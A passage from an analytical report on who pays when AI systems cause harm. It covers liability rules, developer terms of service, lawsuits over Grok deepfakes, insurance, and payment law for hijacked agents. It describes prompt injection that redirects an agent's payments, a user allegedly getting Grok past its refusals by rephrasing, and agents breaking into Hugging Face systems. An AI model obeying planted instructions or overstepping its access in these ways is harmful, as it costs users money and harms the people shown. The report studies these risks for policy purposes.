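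Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, suggest that two careful parties could sometimes divide the loss. The idea goes back at least to the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who saw no reason for either an innocent victim or a blameless injurer to bear the whole loss. Dividing losses can make people careless, but it need not do so if losses are divided only when both sides took proper care. If the victims in the example were business customers, they and the developer might bear $1 million each. Making strangers share the loss would achieve much less, because they don't decide how much anyone uses the agent.

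### Attackers who can't pay

The attacker is the most obvious person to hold liable, but liability deters him only up to the amount he has. In an example from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If he has nothing, liability does not deter him at all. Lawyers call such people judgment-proof.

Attackers are also hard to find. Suppose a man who has only $1,000 causes $50,000 of damage with a jailbroken model, and there is a 2% chance that the victim identifies him and wins in court. His expected payment is $20. Doubling the damages wouldn't change that, because he still couldn't pay more than $1,000.

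Shavell considers several remedies. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose, but it is expensive, and the police still have to catch them. Compulsory insurance works for drivers but is hardly realistic for criminals. The law can also extend liability to someone who has money and can influence the injurer, as it does when it makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. A developer has far less control over a jailbreaker than an employer has over its staff, but it can refuse his requests, restrict his account and ban him. It can do none of these things if he runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

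Companies can be judgment-proof too, and in that case Shavell's results favour negligence over strict liability. An injurer who takes proper care isn't liable under negligence, while under strict liability care only makes him less likely to have to pay. An injurer who can't pay the full loss may therefore take proper care under negligence when he wouldn't under strict liability.

The same thing happens if a company can pay but many victims never find out whose model harmed them. Suppose victims in the three-party example recover only half of the compensation the law entitles them to. If the deployer is careful, a strictly liable developer would expect to pay $2.5 million if it did nothing and $3 million if it took care, so it would do nothing. Under negligence, doing nothing would still cost it $2.5 million, but care would cost only $2 million, so it would take care. Strict liability would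 keep this developer careful only if victims recovered more than two thirds of their losses, compared with 40% under negligence. In practice the gap might be smaller or disappear, because victims have to prove carelessness under negligence and would probably win less often.

### Errors and attacks

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether the developer or the operator should be liable for harm from hallucinations. The operator is a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system's advice. Hallucinations are false but plausible answers that a system gives without any attacker, so the results don't transfer directly to failures caused by an attacker.

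The operator chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one, which is worth more to her but harms the patient if conditions are bad. If the AI system is reliable on this occasion, its advice is correct. If it is hallucinating, its advice is a coin toss. When the system is reliable with probability ρ, the advice is therefore correct with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2.

A system that is reliable 90% of the time gives correct advice 95% of the time. The developer can spend money to make the system more reliable, but the operator can't see how much the developer has spent. The operator can pay to check the advice, though the check may miss a hallucination. She also cares about her reputation, whoever is liable.

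Making the operator liable gives her the right incentives to check the AI's advice and choose a treatment, but it gives the developer no reason to improve the system. Making the developer liable gives it that reason, but the operator may then use the AI partly to shift the blame. Sometimes she instead uses the AI less than she should, because she knows she won't bother to check its advice and fears for her reputation.

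De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability is better only when it is critical to get the operator to check, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to do without checks. They also consider a rule under which the developer pays unless the operator failed to check, much like the combined rule in the three-party example. This rule further narrows the case for operator liability, but courts must be able to tell whether the operator checked.

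They also find that a more accurate technology can make matters worse if it leads operators to stop checking too soon, and that the developer may invest too little in accuracy if operators get better at checking.

Checks would probably remain worthwhile for longer when there is an attacker. In the model, a hallucinating system is right half the time by luck, but an attacker deliberately chooses the wrong answer and tries to get it past the check. An agent could handle ordinary email almost perfectly and still send money to a stranger who found the right wording. High accuracy in normal use therefore wouldn't justify removing the confirmation step.

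Hay and Spier's earlier model (2005), which De Chiara and colleagues discuss, is closer to jailbreaking because it deals with users who harm other people with a product. If users can pay for the harm and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety, making the users liable is enough. If they can't pay in full, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall may be desirable. The shortfall is usually the whole loss when the user is an anonymous jailbreaker.

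### What would be fair?

In the three-party example, a dollar a company saves counts the same as a dollar a victim loses. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, objects to this approach and says courts rarely use it to decide cases. According to Wright, most people think it unjust to expose others, merely for your own benefit, to substantial, foreseeable risks they haven't accepted, even if you gain more than they lose.

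Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, described a related approach based on how much risk the parties impose on each other. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, so it is somewhat fair for each to bear their own bad luck. The women whose photographs Grok altered posed no comparable risk to xAI. This imbalance is a strong moral reason not to leave the remaining loss with third parties, even if no one was careless.

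Control is the most natural guide to which company should pay. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), describe how several companies jointly produce an AI service while each sees and controls only part of it. Their account supports dividing responsibility by what each company could actually see and change, however the contract describes its role. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Anat Lior reaches a similar division. She thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that those that host and deploy models should bear a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

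Control is a flawed test because a company can choose to have less of it. A deployer that keeps no logs can truthfully say it didn't see the attack. A better test would be how much control the company could reasonably have had.

Profit is another reason to make a company pay. If a business earns money from an activity that predictably hurts a few strangers, it seems fair for its revenue to cover their losses. This argument applies well to a paid agent but rather poorly to a model released for free.

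A developer's ability to pay is a poor reason by itself to make it bear the loss, since a rich bystander owes the victim nothing. But ability to pay does affect how much a loss hurts. If the agent in the example had 10 million subscribers, covering the remaining $2 million would cost them 20 cents each, while the same loss might take the savings of a few hundred people. This argument for spreading losses supports a public fund equally well, though, so it doesn't show that the developer in particular should pay.

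Users have consented to some of the risk, but third parties, such as a stranger shown in a fake picture, have consented to none. A company that connected an agent to its payment system after a clear warning has accepted much more of the risk than someone who clicked through the terms of an email assistant, because the email user couldn't have known how often the assistant gets hijacked.

Users also risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human nearest to a highly automated system can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

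A confirmation step can easily shift blame to the user without reducing losses. If an agent asks her to approve forty harmless actions a day, she will probably approve the forty-first, a money transfer, without reading it, and the log will record her approval. The deployer's $1 million step in the example counts as care only because it halves the losses. It would not count if it only produced a record of her consent.

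### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

US law already applies strict liability to some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous however careful people are. Lawyers call them ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI is one of them. He cites developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails are bound to be imperfect. If some of the risk will remain whatever the companies do, he sees no reason to let them leave it with everyone else.

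The company hosting a model and the person using it might then each be liable for the full loss, so a victim could collect from either. Judges and juries also wouldn't need to understand the latest research to decide what reasonable care required. Porcaro's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out with no outside attacker, but his point about imperfect guardrails also applies to jailbreaks.

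A reply to *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that negligence rules may discourage safety research. If a company tests its model, finds a danger and releases the model anyway, the test results could be used against it in court, so it may prefer not to look for dangers. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger, so it has more reason to find out.

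One legal obstacle, which Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury or property damage, whereas hijacked agents mostly cause financial loss and data theft. Shavell (2018) describes another, which is that courts generally require the activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous. A chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use is not uncommon. Shavell considers this requirement an error, as the paper's title, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, suggests. His earlier work on activity levels suggests why, since a danger that survives reasonable care does more total harm when more people create it. A legislature could remove both obstacles by statute.

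Critics of strict liability worry most about lost benefits. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Usefulness alone is not a good objection, because blasting with dynamite is useful and still subject to strict liability, and a valuable product can usually earn enough to cover the harm it does. The objection is stronger when many of the benefits go to people who don't pay the developer, since the developer would then pay for all of the harm and receive only part of the benefit.

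Strict liability could also make filters too strict. In the earlier filter example, a lower threshold prevented $5,000 of losses a day but blocked another 500,000 harmless requests. A strictly liable developer would save the $5,000, while its customers would bear most of the time lost to blocked requests. Competition would limit this, as it did when customers complained about Fable 5, but users of the most capable model may have no equally good alternative.

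A large developer can absorb an occasional $10 million judgment, but the same judgment would bankrupt a start-up and leave the victim unpaid. Strict liability might therefore drive careful small companies out of the market while doing little to deter reckless ones with no assets. Limiting it to the most capable models would spare most small developers, but it wouldn't necessarily help small businesses that build products on those models unless the law held those businesses only to a negligence standard.

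Open-weight models are the hardest case. Under the forum post's proposal, whoever deploys a model would be responsible for what it does, including a private individual who runs one at home. This would spare the publisher but leave the victim with a claim against an attacker who probably can't pay. Making the publisher liable would give the victim someone else to sue, but the publisher may earn nothing from a download and has no control over the model afterwards. It might reasonably stop publishing models, which would hurt everyone who uses them lawfully. A compensation fund would at least pay the victim, and some US states have such funds for people injured by uninsured drivers. However, a fund does little to prevent future attacks unless those who create the risk have to pay into it.

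Finally, developers can point out that the attacker is the guilty one. A developer that compensates his victim should be able to recover the money from him if he can be found. But the attack was still foreseeable, since the safeguards exist to stop people like him. His guilt is therefore a better reason to limit what the developer pays than to excuse it entirely. If the jailbreak gave him nothing he couldn't have found elsewhere, making the developer pay would do little to prevent such attacks.

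One participant in the forum discussion suggested treating a model more leniently if someone had put a lot of effort into tricking it. That would make sense for a fine, which is meant to punish. It is less convincing for compensation, because the victim loses just as much whether the trick took ten minutes or six months.

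## How contracts and insurance move the loss

Companies can set out in a contract who bears a loss, without waiting for a court or legislature to decide. People accept these contracts by ticking a box or just by using the product. A disclaimer says that the product comes with no guarantee, and a cap limits what the company will pay if it is liable anyway. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs, and users often make that promise to the company without knowing it.

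### Terms for consumers

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (27 October 2026) offer Grok to individuals "as is" and make the user "solely responsible for any impact" of using it. This responsibility includes ensuring that suitable safeguards, testing and monitoring are in place, which someone paying $30 a month for a chatbot has no way to do.

As far as the law allows, the company won't compensate users for indirect losses, including "emotional or reputational harm", the main harm a fake nude picture does. It also excludes losses from hacking and tampering unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. If the company's ordinary carelessness let a stranger hijack a user's agent, the user would probably bear the loss.

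Grok's terms are less clear about who is liable for what a hijacked agent does. One sentence makes users liable for actions "you direct", which would help a user whose agent obeyed a stranger. But another makes users responsible for any autonomous action Grok takes on their behalf, including dealings with banks.

OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous year. They required businesses, but not individuals, to indemnify OpenAI, whereas SpaceXSI requires all its users to indemnify it. Anthropic makes its users responsible for "all activity" under their accounts.

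X's own terms cover Grok on X and cap the company's liability at $100. Since 15 January 2026, the terms have also banned jailbreaking and prompt injection. The ban won't stop a determined attacker, but it gives the company grounds to close the attacker's account and sue for breach of contract.

### Terms for businesses

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* leave the customer who deploys the model with most of the risk of misuse. If a third party sues Anthropic over what a customer or its users put into the model, or over a use that breaks Anthropic's rules, the customer must pay for the defence and any judgment. For example, a stranger who jailbreaks a shop's chatbot and gets it to write threats counts as one of the shop's users, so if the victim sues Anthropic, the shop may have to cover the costs. Even a hidden instruction in an email may count as the customer's input, because the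 customer's software passes the email to the model.

The customer doesn't have to pay for any part of a claim that arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, breach of contract or violation of the law, but these exceptions don't include ordinary negligence.

Anthropic promises to defend paying customers against claims that its models infringe copyright or other intellectual property. It makes no such promise about fraud, privacy or fake pictures.

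| What happens | Who pays under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|
| A publisher sues a shop over text the model produced in normal use | Anthropic |
| Someone sues Anthropic after a user jailbreaks the shop's chatbot | Usually the shop |
| Someone sues the shop over a threat its chatbot wrote | The shop |
| A fault in the model costs the shop money | The shop, apart from a capped claim against Anthropic |

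The copyright protection covers only use that follows the terms, so a customer who gets round a safeguard could lose it. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI attached similar conditions when they began offering such protection in autumn 2023. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filters, and the other two exclude customers who disable or ignore theirs. Losing protection is reasonable when the customer switched the filter off, but harsher when somebody else did. OpenAI's exclusion has also applied when a business's own users evaded the safeguards.

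Anthropic also disclaims liability for suspending a service that the law prohibits it from providing, as happened when the government forced Fable 5 offline.

### How a cap works

Under Anthropic's business terms, neither side owes the other more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither can claim for lost profits or data. These limits don't apply to indemnities.

Suppose a firm pays Anthropic $2,000 a month, and an attack on its AI assistant costs it $100,000 in repairs and $200,000 in lost sales. Even if Anthropic is to blame, the firm can't recover the lost sales, and the cap limits its claim for repairs to $24,000, a year of fees. If people whose data leaked also win $500,000 from Anthropic, and the firm's indemnity covers their claim, the firm has to pay all of it. Of the $800,000 in total losses, Anthropic pays $24,000 and the firm pays $776,000.

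The case for capping a developer's liability is that the developer can't see what each customer has connected to its model. A firm that spends $24,000 a year on a model and lets it handle million-dollar payments knows what is at stake and can restrict the payments. But the cap leaves the developer with little contractual reason to prevent losses above it, even though only the developer can retrain the model.

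Courts don't enforce every liability cap. California law, which governs Anthropic's terms for most customers outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for injuries it causes wilfully.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, such as a shared-responsibility schedule that lists which company is responsible for each safeguard. For an email assistant, the developer might agree to test each new version against prompt injection and to warn the deployer of serious flaws within 14 days. The deployer might agree to keep logs and require confirmation before the assistant sends anything to a new address. A duty to warn could have helped Microsoft's customers during the months the company took to fix the EchoLeak flaw.

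A schedule of each company's tasks affects who bears the loss only if the contract also makes a company pay for failing at its own task. Small businesses usually have to accept standard terms. Anthropic's terms, for example, let the customer decide where a person should review the model's output.

### xAI v. Harwood

On 14 July 2026, xAI (now SpaceXSI) sued one of its users, Terry Harwood of South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Harwood was already facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain) describes the case as one of the first of its kind.

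xAI alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children between 8 December 2025 and 18 February 2026 and had Grok turn them into sexual images. Engadget's *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that he used two accounts. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, he opened accounts under false identities and "designed misleading prompts to circumvent Grok's built-in safeguards". Grok refused, xAI says, and he kept submitting altered versions. Harwood had not publicly responded to the suit when it was reported.

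If this is what happened, the safeguards existed and Harwood defeated them, which supports xAI's position that the user is responsible. But it also suggests that a persistent amateur could get past them by rephrasing his requests. Account monitoring should catch a run of refused requests for sexual pictures of children, yet Harwood allegedly continued for ten weeks.

xAI cites its enforcement record in its defence. It says that in 2026 it had sent the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children 73,604 reports, which led to at least 244 arrests, and that it had also suspended 52,222 accounts. These numbers show that the company was acting against abusers, but they also show how many people were trying to misuse its product, and they don't say how many succeeded.

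xAI wants damages and a permanent ban on Harwood's use of Grok. It also wants him to pay its costs if his victims sue it, based on an indemnity clause in its terms. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reproduces the clause, which covers claims "in any way related to" a person's use of the service, including harm from content they generate. Techdirt found no sign at the time that any of Harwood's victims had sued xAI. It also notes that the argument doesn't seem limited to crimes, so xAI could use it against someone who broke a much less serious rule.

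The clause may also cover less than it appears to. Texas courts generally won't make one party pay for another's negligence unless an express and conspicuous contract term requires it. The quoted clause doesn't mention xAI's own negligence. If a victim won because xAI had designed Grok carelessly, Harwood might not have to reimburse xAI.

Even with a fully enforceable indemnity, a developer can recover only what the user can pay. Suppose victims win $5 million from a developer, which spends another $1 million on lawyers, and the user who made the pictures has $200,000. The developer can recover about 3% of its costs. The user's home insurance is unlikely to help, because liability insurance generally doesn't cover harm that the insured person intended. The victims may also want to sue the user, and any money the developer collects from him leaves less for them.

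A lawsuit like this may still deter other users, especially those with something to lose. It also lets xAI argue publicly that users are to blame while several other courts consider whether the company is to blame.

### When the victim has an account

xAI has also used terms of service against someone who says Grok harmed her. On 15 January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued the company in New York over sexualised pictures of her. According to Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design?*, xAI had the case moved from state to federal court and filed its own suit against her in Texas. It claimed that she had broken X's user agreement by suing in New York, because the agreement says that disputes belong in Texas.

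St. Clair called this "ridiculous". Nolan (2026) reports in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex* that she argued the terms didn't apply because she was suing over pictures made of her without her consent, which had nothing to do with her own use of X. She has a good moral point, since anyone could have uploaded a photograph of her to Grok even if she had never joined X. But a clause about where to sue can be broad enough to cover any dispute between a user and the company.

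On 23 June a federal judge in New York enforced the Texas clause. St. Clair had conceded she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. She asked an appeals court to intervene, but the judge refused to pause the transfer in the meantime, as Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports. She also asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. In August xAI asked the court to let the suit continue.

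A forum clause can affect what a victim gets, because suing far from home costs more and the court affects which judge hears the case. It doesn't decide whether the company owes her anything. X has directed federal lawsuits to the Northern District of Texas since late 2024, although its headquarters are in a different district. Nolan notes that Republican presidents appointed ten of the Northern District's 11 active judges, and that the court assigns cases by the division where they are filed. The suits against St. Clair and Harwood both went to Judge Reed O'Connor, who has owned Tesla stock. X hasn't explained its choice of court, but the law professor Eric Goldman called it "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

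Other Grok users have avoided the company's terms by showing that they never properly agreed to them. On 13 August, in the privacy case Skaggs v. X.AI, a federal judge in California refused to enforce the Texas clause in Grok's terms. The sign-up page showed the notice of the terms in small grey type at the bottom of a black screen, well below the buttons for creating an account. The notice on the chat screen was also at the bottom, far from the box where people typed. Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, thinks the company could easily have fixed this, for example by putting the notice above the buttons.

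Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) reports that in October another California judge refused to send a subscriber's complaint to private arbitration because the sign-up notice was too inconspicuous. The current terms send disputes to arbitration if the Texas clause is unenforceable, but that won't help the company against someone who never agreed to the terms.

The class action over Grok's pictures raises the same problem with X's terms. xAI says that three of the four plaintiffs twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about new terms and then kept using X. The plaintiffs' lawyers reply that xAI hasn't produced the sign-up screens their clients saw. One plaintiff joined in March 2009, when the terms didn't bind users to future changes. On 28 September the judge declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit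 Paused Or Transferred*.

The fourth plaintiff isn't alleged to be an X user, and a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. SpaceXSI's terms now refer to "your or others'" use of the service, but that wording alone can't bind someone who never agreed to them.

A developer and a deployer cannot agree between themselves that a stranger will bear her own loss. If she has a valid claim against the developer, she can collect from it, and the developer can then seek reimbursement from the deployer if the deployer agreed to indemnify it. Even if the indemnity covers the full loss, a deployer with only $50,000 cannot reimburse a $500,000 award, so the developer still bears $450,000.

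### What insurance covers

The shop's promise would be worth more if an insurer covered it. For years many business policies didn't mention AI, so a business could argue that they covered harm from it. Insurers have begun to exclude that harm. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that protects a business when someone sues it for an injury, damaged property or certain other harms such as defamation. One version excludes all of these when generative AI is involved. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation and invasion of privacy, the category most relevant to a fake picture.

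Because the exclusions are optional, two shops with the same chatbot may have different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that would remove cover for almost any use of AI from policies that protect company directors and professionals.

Even a policy without an AI exclusion may not cover an indemnity. General liability policies usually exclude liability that a business took on only by contract, with exceptions mainly for injuries and property damage. A shop that promised to cover Anthropic's losses from a privacy claim might therefore have to pay them itself.

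Cyber insurance is more promising when an attacker has manipulated a model. Since 2024 the insurer AXA XL has offered an extension for businesses developing generative AI that covers data poisoning. Coalition, another cyber insurer, amended its policies that year to specify coverage for security failures caused by AI and for payments that employees make after being fooled by a deepfake. In 2025 some Lloyd's of London insurers, working through a company called Armilla, began covering losses from underperforming AI tools. That policy can pay without an attack, but only if the tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it, so a tool that was always easy to hijack might not qualify.

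Insurers usually want evidence before they cover such risks. Armilla tests a model first, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance to an audit that includes simulated attacks. Cyber insurers have long asked whether a business requires a second proof of identity at login. For AI agents, insurers could usefully require spending limits, logs and human approval of risky actions. If an insurer charges deployers less for coverage when they adopt these measures, they have a reason to do so even when their contracts with developers don't give them one.

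### Many losses from one model

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an attack on their AI systems. An insurer can expect ten losses a year, totaling $10 million. If the losses are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 1 in 500. The insurer could charge each business $15,000, collect $15 million, and keep a modest reserve for bad years.

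Now suppose all 1,000 businesses rely on the same model, and a single flaw exposes all of them or none. Each still has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, so the expected total loss is still $10 million a year. But each year there is now a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, of which the year's premiums would cover 1.5%.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

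Real losses would fall between the two examples. A universal jailbreak or a flaw like EchoLeak can expose every customer of a product at once, but what each customer loses depends on what its system can do. A shop whose agent can't make payments, for example, won't lose money through fraudulent ones. Limits that deployers place on their systems therefore make losses less correlated as well as smaller, which gives insurers another reason to require them.

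Insurers can limit the total they will pay for one event, or pass part of the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. But reinsurers could also face many claims at once if many of their clients have insured users of the same few models. Governments have sometimes covered part of the losses when private insurers withdrew, as the United States did for terrorism after 2001. Doing the same for AI would leave taxpayers bearing part of the risk that developers and deployers create.

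When insurers exclude AI-related claims altogether, the victims may lose as much as the policyholders. A small deployer with $50,000 and no coverage can't pay a $500,000 judgment, even if a court finds it entirely at fault.

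## Who pays when a hijacked agent spends money

Unlike a small deployer, a bank can nearly always pay. Payment law also has detailed rules about theft, though lawmakers wrote most of them before AI agents existed. The rules usually depend on whether the customer authorised the payment, which is hard to determine when she authorised an agent and a stranger took control of it.

Suppose a woman asks her shopping agent to buy a laptop for up to $2,000. A hidden instruction on a product page makes the agent send the $2,000 to a thief. Whether she gets the money back depends largely on how the agent paid.

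| How the agent paid | Main test | Out of pocket first | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Did the agent have authority, and did the goods arrive as agreed? | The card issuer | The seller or the seller's bank, sometimes the issuer |
| US consumer bank transfer | Did someone without authority start the transfer, and had she given him the means of access? | The customer | Unsettled |
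| US business wire | Did the bank follow an agreed and reasonable security procedure in good faith? | The business | The business |
| UK bank transfer | Did she consent, and if so, did someone deceive her? | The customer | The banks in some cases, unsettled in others |

### By credit card

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the agent could act for her. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the law firm Goodwin, says apparent authority arguably covers an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

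Even if the payment was authorised, the woman can also dispute the charge on the ground that the laptop never arrived, as it won't if the thief's web shop is fake. She can withhold the $2,000 while the issuer investigates. The issuer can then reverse the payment through the card network (a chargeback), and the shop's bank has to return the money. If the thief has emptied his account, that bank, which let him accept cards, bears the loss.

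An honest shop may bear the loss instead if the hidden instruction makes the agent buy a laptop from a real retailer and ship it to the thief. Reshmi Suresh of the payment processor Worldpay writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the risk of fraud if the agent proved its identity properly. It is less clear who pays if the customer says her agent misunderstood her. Goodwin expects merchants to bear most such losses in practice. Large merchants can use contracts to pass the risk to the agent's provider, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

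### By bank transfer in the United States

If the agent sends the money from her bank account, a federal rule called Regulation E limits her loss from an unauthorised transfer. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than her started it without actual authority and she got no benefit from it. She loses at most $50 if she reports it within two business days of finding out, or at most $500 if she takes longer. If the transfer was authorised, she can lose all $2,000.

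The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, explain that a bank can't increase a customer's share of the loss because she was careless, or use a contract to take away her rights. But if she gave someone an "access device", which CFPB rules define as a card, code or other means of access to the account, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Nobody has settled whether connecting an AI agent to an account falls under this exception.

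The bank's best argument comes from the rule's official commentary, under which a customer who lends her card to a relative bears the whole loss if the relative takes more than she agreed to. An agent that spends money on the wrong thing looks similar, and Goodwin considers the question largely settled in the bank's favour.

The customer can reply that the exception doesn't apply to anyone who obtained access through fraud. The CFPB gives the example of a consumer who shares her account details with a merchant or lender. If a hacker steals the details from that company and moves her money, the transfer is unauthorised. That consumer never trusted the hacker, just as the woman with the shopping agent never trusted the thief.

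Neither comparison fits exactly. The relative chooses to take the money, while a hijacked agent follows a stranger's instruction. The hacker uses the account details to make the transfer himself, but the thief never sees those details. Regulation E uses "person" to mean people and organisations, not AI models, so a court would have to decide who started the transfer. If the thief did, using the agent as his tool, the transfer was probably unauthorised. If the woman did, by setting up the agent, she may have no more protection than someone whom a scammer talks into sending money, and Regulation E usually doesn't protect such people.

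The customer's reading seems better when an agent is hijacked, because she neither chose the payment nor knew about it. It is much weaker when the agent makes an ordinary mistake. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by another law firm, FBT Gibbons, describes an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, and suggests that this payment was probably authorised. A customer may therefore need to prove there was an attack, and would need the agent provider's logs to do so.

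Chanté Eliaszadeh, an AI and cryptocurrency lawyer, sets out both readings in Jaupi (2026), *AI Agents Can Move Money*. Eliaszadeh said in August that no court or regulator had chosen between them and that "the loss allocation for the whole agentic-payments economy rides on it".

### By business wire

Suppose the agent works for a small firm and sends the $2,000 by wire. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state has adopted, lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

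A hijacked agent can pass these checks because it uses the firm's real credentials. The firm can still avoid the loss by proving that the order didn't come from anyone it had trusted with payments or anyone who got in through the firm's systems. That is hard to prove when the firm's own agent sent the order. The firm would probably bear the loss and try to recover it from the agent's supplier, whose contract may cap the claim.

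Two court decisions on earlier thefts show what counts as commercially reasonable. In 2012 a federal appeals court sided with Patco, a construction company in Maine. Thieves had transferred more than $588,000 of its money, part of which the bank blocked or recovered. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank acted on the warnings. In 2014 another appeals court ruled against Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that lost $440,000. Its bank had offered to require two employees to approve each transfer, and the company had declined. A firm that turns down human approval because it wants its agent to work alone could also have to bear its own loss.

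These state rules have traditionally covered wires sent by consumers too. Gygi (2025) argues in the *Fordham Law Review* that courts should accept the CFPB's view that the federal law behind Regulation E covers the parts of the process that aren't themselves wire transfers.

### By bank transfer in the United Kingdom

In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank, usually by entering a PIN or using her fingerprint. Coyle explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that it doesn't matter whether an AI system chose the goods. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show that the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. A bank that skipped a required identity check must generally refund the payment too.

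If the woman approved the payment herself, she may still get her money back under separate rules for people tricked into sending it. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers for this kind of fraud on UK transfers. When the scheme began, the limit was £85,000 and a bank could deduct up to £100, so she would get back at least £1,400 of the roughly £1,500 she lost. Her bank and the thief's bank split the cost equally, which gives the thief's bank a reason to look for criminals among its customers.

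These rules apply when someone deceives the customer, for example when she sees the payment and thinks it is going to a shop. If she had given the agent standing permission and never saw the payment, only the agent was deceived. Coyle warns that such losses could go uncovered, because the payment may count as authorised even though the customer made no real decision about it.

A British customer who checked the payment and was fooled may therefore have more protection than one who didn't check. In the United States, the customer who checked may have less, because approving the transfer herself would weaken her claim under Regulation E.

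### What the card companies offer

Card networks are setting conditions for agents partly to prevent disputes over agents' spending. Companies that connect agents to Visa's agent payment service must register. The agent receives a token instead of the card number. The customer sets up a passkey to prove her identity and approves the agent's purchase instructions. Visa says that only that agent can use the token and that Visa's controls are meant to keep payments in line with what the customer asked for.

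FBT Gibbons reports that by April 2026 Visa's public rulebook contained explicit provisions on agents, while Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents. Mastercard sets its requirements through its Agent Pay programme, under which agents must be registered and verified before they can make payments.

These controls should stop the theft if the woman approved a purchase from one named shop. They might not if she approved any laptop up to $2,000, since a payment to the thief's fake shop would fit her instructions. Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid but "still misaligned with intent". According to Suresh, the networks haven't yet changed who is liable when an agent pays.

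Better records would help settle disputes, but they don't determine who should pay. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to look for one. The shop, the agent provider and the payment service each have accurate records, but nothing links the charge to the user's instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol can supply some of the missing evidence, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. Honest merchants need this evidence too, because a customer who regrets a purchase could falsely claim that her agent acted without her permission.

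American Express went further in April 2026, when it announced that it would "in the future" protect cardholders from charges caused by the errors of registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits this protection to US credit cards and requires the agent to have sent the company the purchase instructions that the customer confirmed. Errors include any purchase that departs from those instructions. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible, and the company may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" laptop.

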